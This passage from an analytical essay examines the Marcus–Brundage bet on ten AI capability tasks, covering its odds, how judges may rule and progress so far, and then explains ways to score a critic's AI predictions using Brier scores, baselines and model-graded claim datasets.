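which gives p = 20/22, or about 91%. At any lower chance, he should expect to lose money. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, each would need a chance of about 89%, including the one that asks for Nobel-caliber discoveries.

Marcus breaks even at the same 91%, so he could think Brundage would probably win and still want the bet. If he put the chance of success at 80%, his expected gain would be $2,400 (20% of $20,000 minus 80% of $2,000). The two men added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and advising readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds", apparently because people had taken the odds as a sign that Marcus had doubts. The advice is correct, since the odds show only that Marcus put the chance below 91%.

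Marcus evidently expects to win his bet with Brundage. Soon after making it, he predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. A year later, he predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027. The two had agreed that solving eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

Both men also pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. The odds stay the same, because Brundage will direct $2,000 of Marcus's money if he wins and lose control of $20,000 of his own if he loses.

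At one point, forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning his bet with Marcus, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The same page shows a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030. So forecasters thought Marcus would probably win the bet he made with Brundage but lose a bet much like the one Musk ignored. The later deadline explains some of that gap, and the lower threshold explains much of the rest.

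### What the judges may decide

The two bettors have to agree on a panel of judges, since the terms name nobody. Judges may consult anyone, take months to decide, and rule on how general a system is. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed.

The most important rule requires the panel to decide whether a task that nobody has attempted was technically feasible at a modest cost. The terms put that cost at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can therefore count even if no company expected to profit from it. This is fair to Brundage, but the judges may have to estimate what a system would have done.

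The tasks come from the 2022 challenge and from the list Marcus published for Musk in April 2024. Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking, driving and other physical work, and added "with little or no human involvement" to the three tasks that mention prizes.

| | Task | Words that would decide a ruling | Done as worded by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream movie, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | "know when to laugh"; nothing that "didn't actually happen" | Open |
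| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | "reliably" | Probably |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries as good as those in The New York Times | "engaging"; "obvious hallucinations" | Not shown |
| 4 | Learn the basics of a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | "almost any" | Partly |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | "any cases"; the number of briefs | Yes for one brief; not shown for many |
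| 6 | Write over 10,000 lines of code from a plain-language description | "reliably"; "bug-free" | No, if "bug-free" is literal |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction | "caliber" | No |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | "caliber" | Not shown |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | "paradigm-shifting"; "little or no human involvement" | Disputed |
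| 10 | Turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check | "arbitrary", now 20 papers out of 20 | Probably |

### Stories and games

The task involving novels was the first that AI appeared to have passed. Jessica Taylor wrote in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could "perhaps" pass it by the end of 2025, and models have improved considerably since. A panel could settle the question in a week with a few unpublished novels and some attentive readers.

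Movies are harder to call, because a model has to see and hear as well as follow a plot. Machine vision was uneven, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. In the November exam of easy questions, visual perception still caused most of the errors. Neither result directly measures how well models understand movies. When a reader asked about films with ambiguous endings, Marcus replied under Marcus and Brundage that, though he isn't a judge, he would accept "hard to say" with considerations on each side as a great answer. That standard is generous, and the judges would still have to decide whether a film is ambiguous.

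Of the first four tasks, the video-game task has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from unusual games. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its earlier reasoning preserved, which fits the "original puzzles" part of the task very well. However, the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and played on a small grid, while the task covers "almost any" new game.

Results on commercial games are mixed. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours of play. Players have written about both games for decades, so Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game, is a better test. AI agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. A judge who emphasized "the basics" could pass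 them on the results at the basic difficulty, but one who emphasized "master" would look at the results at the higher difficulty.

### Briefs, obituaries and code

One reader of the bet objected that anyone can get "a single fluke", such as one brief with no invented cases. The terms don't specify how many briefs the system has to write. If each citation has a 1% chance of being invented and a brief has 30 citations, there is a 74% chance that one brief will have no invented citations, but only a 5% chance that ten in a row will have none.

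Lawyers are still being caught with AI fabrications. Fortune (2026) mentions a law firm that publicly apologized for them in 2025, and an MIT study in which models succeeded less often at legal work than at the average job. Stanford HAI puts performance in professional fields, including legal reasoning, at 60% to 90%. But this evidence comes from ordinary use and general tests. The bet allows ten weeks of engineering, which is enough time to write a program that looks up every citation in a database and rejects briefs with cases that don't exist. With that check, the system could probably meet the condition about invented cases, and the remaining dispute would be over whether its briefs were "cogent" and "persuasive".

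The same kind of check would help with obituaries, though a life story contains many facts that no database holds. The task forbids only "obvious" hallucinations, which may be a looser standard than a newspaper's fact-checkers would apply. An amendment made the task harder by requiring the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. The August Planned Obsolescence review described AI agents' writing as still poor, so quality looks like a greater obstacle than accuracy.

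Models can now write very large programs, but not flawless ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes two very large software projects on which AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, almost entirely by itself. In one, it came close to beating a commercial program in some respects. The code was low in quality, and that project still had bugs and missing features. The author expected that by the end of 2026 models would have an even chance of completing easily checked projects that would take humans years, but would be 90% reliable only on work that would take humans hours or days.

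Results are similar on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the tasks. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600, a tiny fraction of what the bet allows. But a 56% success rate doesn't meet the bet's requirement of "reliably", and a program that passes its tests can still contain bugs.

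Most human programmers could not meet the "bug-free" requirement if it were taken literally. At one bug per 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. Another reader pointed out that 10,000 lines can be a compiler or a simple website, which differ greatly in difficulty. The panel will need to decide how hard the program has to be and how long people may search it for bugs.

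### Prizes and proofs

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two tasks, so he needs it to complete at least one of the three that mention prizes. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, made this point to Marcus and added that everyone agreed AI hadn't done so yet. Since the mathematical results of autumn 2026, it is harder to assume that everyone still agrees.

The book task is the furthest from done. It requires both fiction and nonfiction, and nobody has a strong candidate for either. Screenplays should be easier because they are shorter, but there is no good evidence that AI has written one of Oscar caliber. One reader suggested mixing AI texts with prizewinning human works the judges hadn't read, to see whether the judges could tell them apart. That would be a sensible test, and it could be run before the deadline.

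The discovery task is Brundage's best chance of the three. Models have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and both results seem to meet the standard of a Nobel Prize. It is less clear that they meet the rest of the wording. The task says "scientific", and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. It also says "paradigm-shifting", which suggests a new way of seeing a subject, and a proof of a conjecture from 1859 may not qualify because it answers an old question. A mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, so it involved more than the "little" human involvement the task allows. The Navier–Stokes proof fits that condition better.

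Another reader mentioned AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures and whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. It would fail the condition about human involvement because people designed it for that one problem, but the award shows that a prize committee can recognize a discovery made with AI.

The proof task is much better defined, partly because the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure. After a discussion with Davis, the bettors adopted a proper test. The system must convert all 20 papers it is given, which come from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in computer-readable libraries, or that the system can add by reading a limited number of extra pages. The bettors left that number to be announced.

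Claude Fable 5.2 has already converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was much harder than most papers on such a list would be. Converting all 20 papers is still a strict standard, because a system that converts 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time. An even chance of passing requires a rate of about 97%.

### The count so far

Taylor marked Marcus's forecast for 2025 as correct because AI could not do any four of the tasks. In his own review that December, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four "or maybe any". On September 2, 2026, he put the number solved at "approximately zero". That estimate came before the Riemann proof, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, and it now looks too low. During 2025, Brundage forecast "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027".

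A strict judge in December 2026 could count two tasks as passed, the novels and the proofs. A lenient one, who accepts a single good example and takes untested tasks to be feasible, could pass everything except the books and the screenplays, giving Brundage the minimum of eight he needs. With a year to go, the 17% that forecasters once gave him looks too low, but 91% still looks too high because so much depends on one disputed task.

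The same evidence is relevant to the challenge that Musk ignored. AI can probably do two of those five tasks. Doing either the movie task or the coding task would bring the total to three, and three years remain before the deadline.

Only the proof task has a required number of successes. If the judges set similar numbers for the other tasks before the deadline, such as ten briefs on unfamiliar facts with every citation checked, a strict judge and a lenient one would reach much more similar verdicts.

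## How to add up a critic's record

Marcus has made more than two thousand claims about AI, and a bet settles only a handful. People who argue about him usually want one figure for how often he was right. The obvious one, the percentage of his claims that came true, is easy to calculate but can be badly misleading.

### What a percentage leaves out

Scoring critics by the percentage of their predictions that came true gives safe claims the same weight as risky ones. On Marcus's list for 2024, "no GPT-5" and "no robust solution to hallucinations" count equally toward his total, though most forecasters doubted the first and hardly anyone doubted the second.

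Repetition distorts the figure too. Suppose a critic writes 50 times that models still make things up, which is true, and makes ten other predictions that all fail. The critic is right 83% of the time if every statement counts (50 of 60), but only 9% of the time if the repeated claim counts once (1 of 11). Merging claims makes sense when the same evidence settles all of them. "GPT-4 will hallucinate" and "GPT-5 will hallucinate" are separate forecasts because GPT-5 might have turned out differently, but 20 posts in one month predicting that GPT-4 will hallucinate are one forecast.

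The programmer Dan Luu faced this problem in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, which reviews another widely cited critic of the AI industry. When Luu reviewed futurists' predictions in 2022, he read whole books and generally stopped once an author became repetitive. Zitron repeats himself so much that Luu would have stopped after a few predictions, so he had ChatGPT list predictions and then looked at the posts himself. He dropped those that were unfalsifiable or bound to come true. For example, Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user counted this as a failure because OpenAI survived. Luu pointed out that OpenAI did raise the money, but he gave Zitron no credit, since a company that can't cover its costs has few other options.

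Leaving out undecided claims can also distort a critic's record. If 40 of a critic's 100 claims have come true, 10 have failed and 50 are still open, the critic is right on 80% of the decided ones, but the final figure could be anything from 40% to 90%. The score is also biased if forecasts have no deadline, because each can then be decided only one way. A forecast of a crash can only be proved right, so a critic who predicts nothing else would score 100% on decided claims, while one who only says "never" would score zero. It's better to report the number of open claims next to the numbers right and wrong.

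The accuracy percentage for the same list of predictions depends heavily on who grades it. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86% for his predictions. Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%.

### The Brier score and a baseline

When forecasters state probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of

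(p − o)²

over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% adds 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The formula rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is q, a forecaster who says p should expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score still doesn't show whether the forecasts were hard to make. Imagine that the current model gets 10% of questions wrong in each of ten subjects, and that Ann and Ben both make one forecast per subject about how the next model will do on 50 new questions. Ann predicts that it will get at least one wrong. Ben predicts that it will get at least five wrong, which would mean little or no progress. Both give every forecast a 90% chance, and both are right nine times out of ten. Their Brier scores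 are the same:

(9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.09

Comparing each prediction with a simple baseline, such as "the next model halves the error rate", helps separate safe predictions from risky ones. If the current model gets 10% of questions wrong, this baseline assumes the next will get 5% wrong. The chance of at least one error in 50 questions is then 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, while the chance of at least five is only 10%. The last row of the table gives the skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who does as well as the baseline gets 0.

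| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each subject | At least 1 error in 50 | At least 5 errors in 50 |
| Forecasts that came true | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Chance according to the baseline | 92% | 10% |
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Skill score | about 0 | 0.88 |

Ann's forecasts were no better than a rule of thumb. Ben correctly predicted that progress was about to stall, and his prediction would be very useful to anyone planning to build on the next model.

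The result depends on the baseline, so the scorer should choose one before looking at the outcomes. A baseline of "the next model is no better" would give Ben's forecasts a 57% chance and lower his skill score to 0.55. Real models have done both better and worse than the halving rule predicts. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with reasoning, factual errors on typical ChatGPT prompts fell by slightly more than two halvings, but from o1 to o3, errors about public figures doubled. A critic who had forecast that doubling would have easily beaten the halving baseline.

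### When the critic gave no probabilities

Critics rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores without making up numbers. One way to assign numbers is to treat strong language as a high probability. For example, Zitron wrote that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive. The app reached 750 million users. Luu argues that forecasters should almost never be wrong about claims they make with that much confidence.

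This is a fair criticism of the way Zitron writes, but a scorer still has no probability to use. His remark adds 0.98 to the sum of squared errors if it meant 99% and 0.49 if it meant 70%, so a scorer who converts an insult into a probability is choosing the size of the penalty.

It's safer to leave out the critic's confidence and use only the baseline's probabilities. Their sum is the expected number of correct claims, which can be compared with the actual number. The sum is 9.2 for Ann and 1.0 for Ben, and each got nine right. In a real case, forecasters gave "no GPT-5 in 2024", without Marcus's addition "or disappointing GPT-5", a 24% chance that January, so a critic who predicted it gains 0.76 of a claim over expectation. If "no robust solution to hallucinations" had a 98% chance, a critic who predicted it gains 0.02. It would take 38 correct predictions that safe to gain as much as the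 one about GPT-5.

Someone has to choose the baseline's probabilities, but readers can see them and substitute their own. Old prediction-market prices are the best source because nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

### Goldblatt's 2,218 claims

davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, presents the largest attempt to score one critic. Dave Goldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT go through the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. They extracted 2,218 claims, nearly five per post, and judged them on the evidence available on March 2, 2026.

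Claude used its own judgment to give each claim a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradicted". As a check, ChatGPT compared 164 themes with documentation from AI companies. The two sets of results were then reconciled. According to Goldblatt, they agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws, and disagreed on borderline cases.

Goldblatt's main finding is that Marcus was right more often than wrong where the evidence allowed a check. Marcus did best with specific, technical claims about something that was broken. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the website frontpage, Goldblatt said that 57% of 120 claims about hallucination (about 68) were "supported", while 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble (about 26) were "contradicted". These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the remaining claims in each group may include undecided ones. Goldblatt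 said that claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall" fared worst against the evidence, and that Marcus made more of them even as the evidence against them grew.

Many of the claims aren't forecasts. One commenter listed some that Claude had marked as supported, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" and Marcus's remark that he had seen no "vision" in a presentation of Tesla's robot. These statements may be true, but they don't help anyone judge whether Marcus can predict what the next model will do. The commenter's conclusion that the dataset shows nothing about Marcus goes a bit too far, since the differences between subjects may still be informative. But the finding that he was "more right than wrong" covers everything he asserted, including the obvious claims.

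Some readers thought the main problem was that Marcus's safe claims support his risky ones. Suppose a critic argues that models hallucinate, that businesses can't rely on software that hallucinates, and that the AI industry will therefore collapse within a year. If the first two claims are true but the industry doesn't collapse, the critic scores 67%, although the conclusion was wrong. One commenter suggested giving true claims less weight when they support a false one. That seems to undervalue the true claims, which may be useful by themselves. A scorer can instead report separate totals for premises and conclusions.

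Scoring claims one at a time also hides contradictions, so a critic who makes incompatible predictions can get credit for a correct one whatever happens. Zitron said that Google was desperately putting AI into everything, but also that it was absurd to expect 500 million people to use Gemini. As one of Luu's readers pointed out, a company that puts its AI into everything can get almost any number of users it wants.

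The scoring date matters most for claims about a bubble. The AI industry hadn't crashed by March 2026, but a forecast without a deadline should have been scored "open" then, not "contradicted". On November 5, Marcus (2026) announced that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he wrote that markets had lost $2.5 trillion. One bad day doesn't show that a bubble has burst, but it illustrates why a scorer shouldn't mark an undated forecast false just because it hasn't come true yet.

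### Can models judge the claims?

Goldblatt acknowledged that no person checked Claude's verdicts, and that it is circular to have language models score claims about language models. It isn't obvious which side the circularity favors. Checking claims against company documents has a clearer bias because, as one commenter noted, OpenAI is unlikely to confirm on its blog that it is bad at something.

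Claude also stored its verdicts without reasons or sources. One claim it marked as supported was that Tesla's names for its driver-assistance software mislead customers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt said that evidence for this exists, including government investigations, but that the dataset contains none of it.

Goldblatt invited readers to report mistakes, but one refused, saying Goldblatt should have done the checking. Reports from readers wouldn't give an error rate, since people mostly look up the claims that annoy them. Human graders could check 200 randomly chosen claims and estimate the share of wrong verdicts to within about seven percentage points. This would take perhaps a week and would answer the most serious objection to the dataset.

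*Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the fact-checking platform Lenz, shows how much the choice of model can matter. It tested five leading models of 2026, all with web search, on the same 997 user-submitted claims. Each model gave each claim one of five verdicts, from "True" to "False".

| Model | "True" | "True" or "Mostly True" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar Deep Research | 32% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 67% |
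| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 71% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 67% |

A critic who had made all these claims would have been right 32% of the time by one model's verdicts and 60% by another's. Also counting "Mostly True" as right narrows the range to 60% to 73%, so much of the disagreement is about whether claims are "True" or "Mostly True". But on 23% of the claims, at least two models' verdicts were two or more steps apart, such as "True" and "Mixed".

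The Claude and GPT models chose the same verdict 67% of the time. All five models agreed about half the time when the majority verdict was "True" or "False", but only about one time in ten when it was something in between. The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on 76% of answers, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they agreed. The study has no answer key, so it measures disagreement rather than error. Even so, the results are a bad sign for scoring critics automatically, because critics' claims often depend on words such as "reliable" and "common" and so tend to call for a verdict in between.

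Goldblatt described the dataset as "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict", which seems right. It is a useful index of what Marcus said and when, but its percentages shouldn't settle an argument about him.

### Forecasts from the other side

A critic's record means more when compared with other people's. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* gives verdicts on 12 forecasts for that year, mostly by people who expected rapid progress. Nine overestimated AI. One of these was that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the best score was 37.2%. Another was that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. One forecast was partly right, and Taylor's own, about the word puzzle, was too pessimistic. She marked only Marcus's forecast, about the tasks in his bet with Brundage, as simply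 correct.

This doesn't show that critics forecast better than optimists. Taylor calls her yearly collection a convenience sample and points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results. People who expect an ordinary year have little reason to post about it. Marcus also chose what to predict, and his prediction was a safe one.

True-or-false verdicts also don't show how wrong a forecast was. One of the 12 gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the forecast received a Brier score of 0.36. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about nine months after the deadline, but the score doesn't depend on how late the solution came.

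For forecasts about speed, a scorer can compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, does this for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. It found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so progress expected to take 12 months would take about 18. The group was grading its own work, but the figure is informative because it shows how large the error was.

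The fairest way to compare forecasters is to ask them all the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. The organizers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and they tended to expect advanced AI fairly soon, so they weren't a cross-section of opinion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reports on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Since even one of the best forecasters was wrong in both directions, "too optimistic" or "too pessimistic" would be an odd summary of a whole record. A critic who answered the same questions would get a score that anyone could compare with 421 others.

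### Tasks in pairs

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 use a format that critics could adopt. In January she named an easier task and a harder task in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If her probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of August 13.

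| Area | 80% task | In August | 20% task | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
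| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Disputed |

The pairs show where Cotra expected progress to stop, and she can be wrong in either direction. If AI did all ten tasks by December, her Brier score would be 0.34, worse than if she had given every task a 50% chance. If it did only the five easier tasks, her score would be 0.04.

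People can still argue about wording under this format. Cotra was mainly thinking of the mathematics when she wrote the forecast about a journal paper, and AI agents had since settled more than a dozen open questions. But several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Readers can calculate how much this dispute matters. Assuming AI did all five easier tasks and none of the other harder ones, her score would be 0.10 if the paper counted and 0.04 if it didn't. Cotra also decided afterward that she had set the two video tasks too close together in difficulty.

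She used models to help with the scoring too, but she checked their verdicts. Claude Fable first scored the four-minute video as something AI had already done. When she asked for specific examples, Fable and GPT's Sol model found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. The models also gave different verdicts on the birthday party, and she accepted Sol's, which was that there was no evidence an agent had organized one. Asking for an example changed one verdict out of ten, and nobody asked for examples for the 2,218 verdicts in Goldblatt's dataset.

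Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but noted that tasks that are easy to specify are easier for AI.

Marcus's forecast that hallucinations would "continue to haunt" AI in 2025 would fit this format well. He could have given an 80% chance that OpenAI's best model of the year would make a factual error in more than 2% of its responses to typical ChatGPT prompts, and a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 10%. The rate for GPT-5 with reasoning was 4.8%, so the first prediction would have come true and the second would not, giving him a Brier score of 0.04. Good thresholds are easy to pick afterward, but picking them in December 2024 would have required estimating how quickly the error rate was falling.
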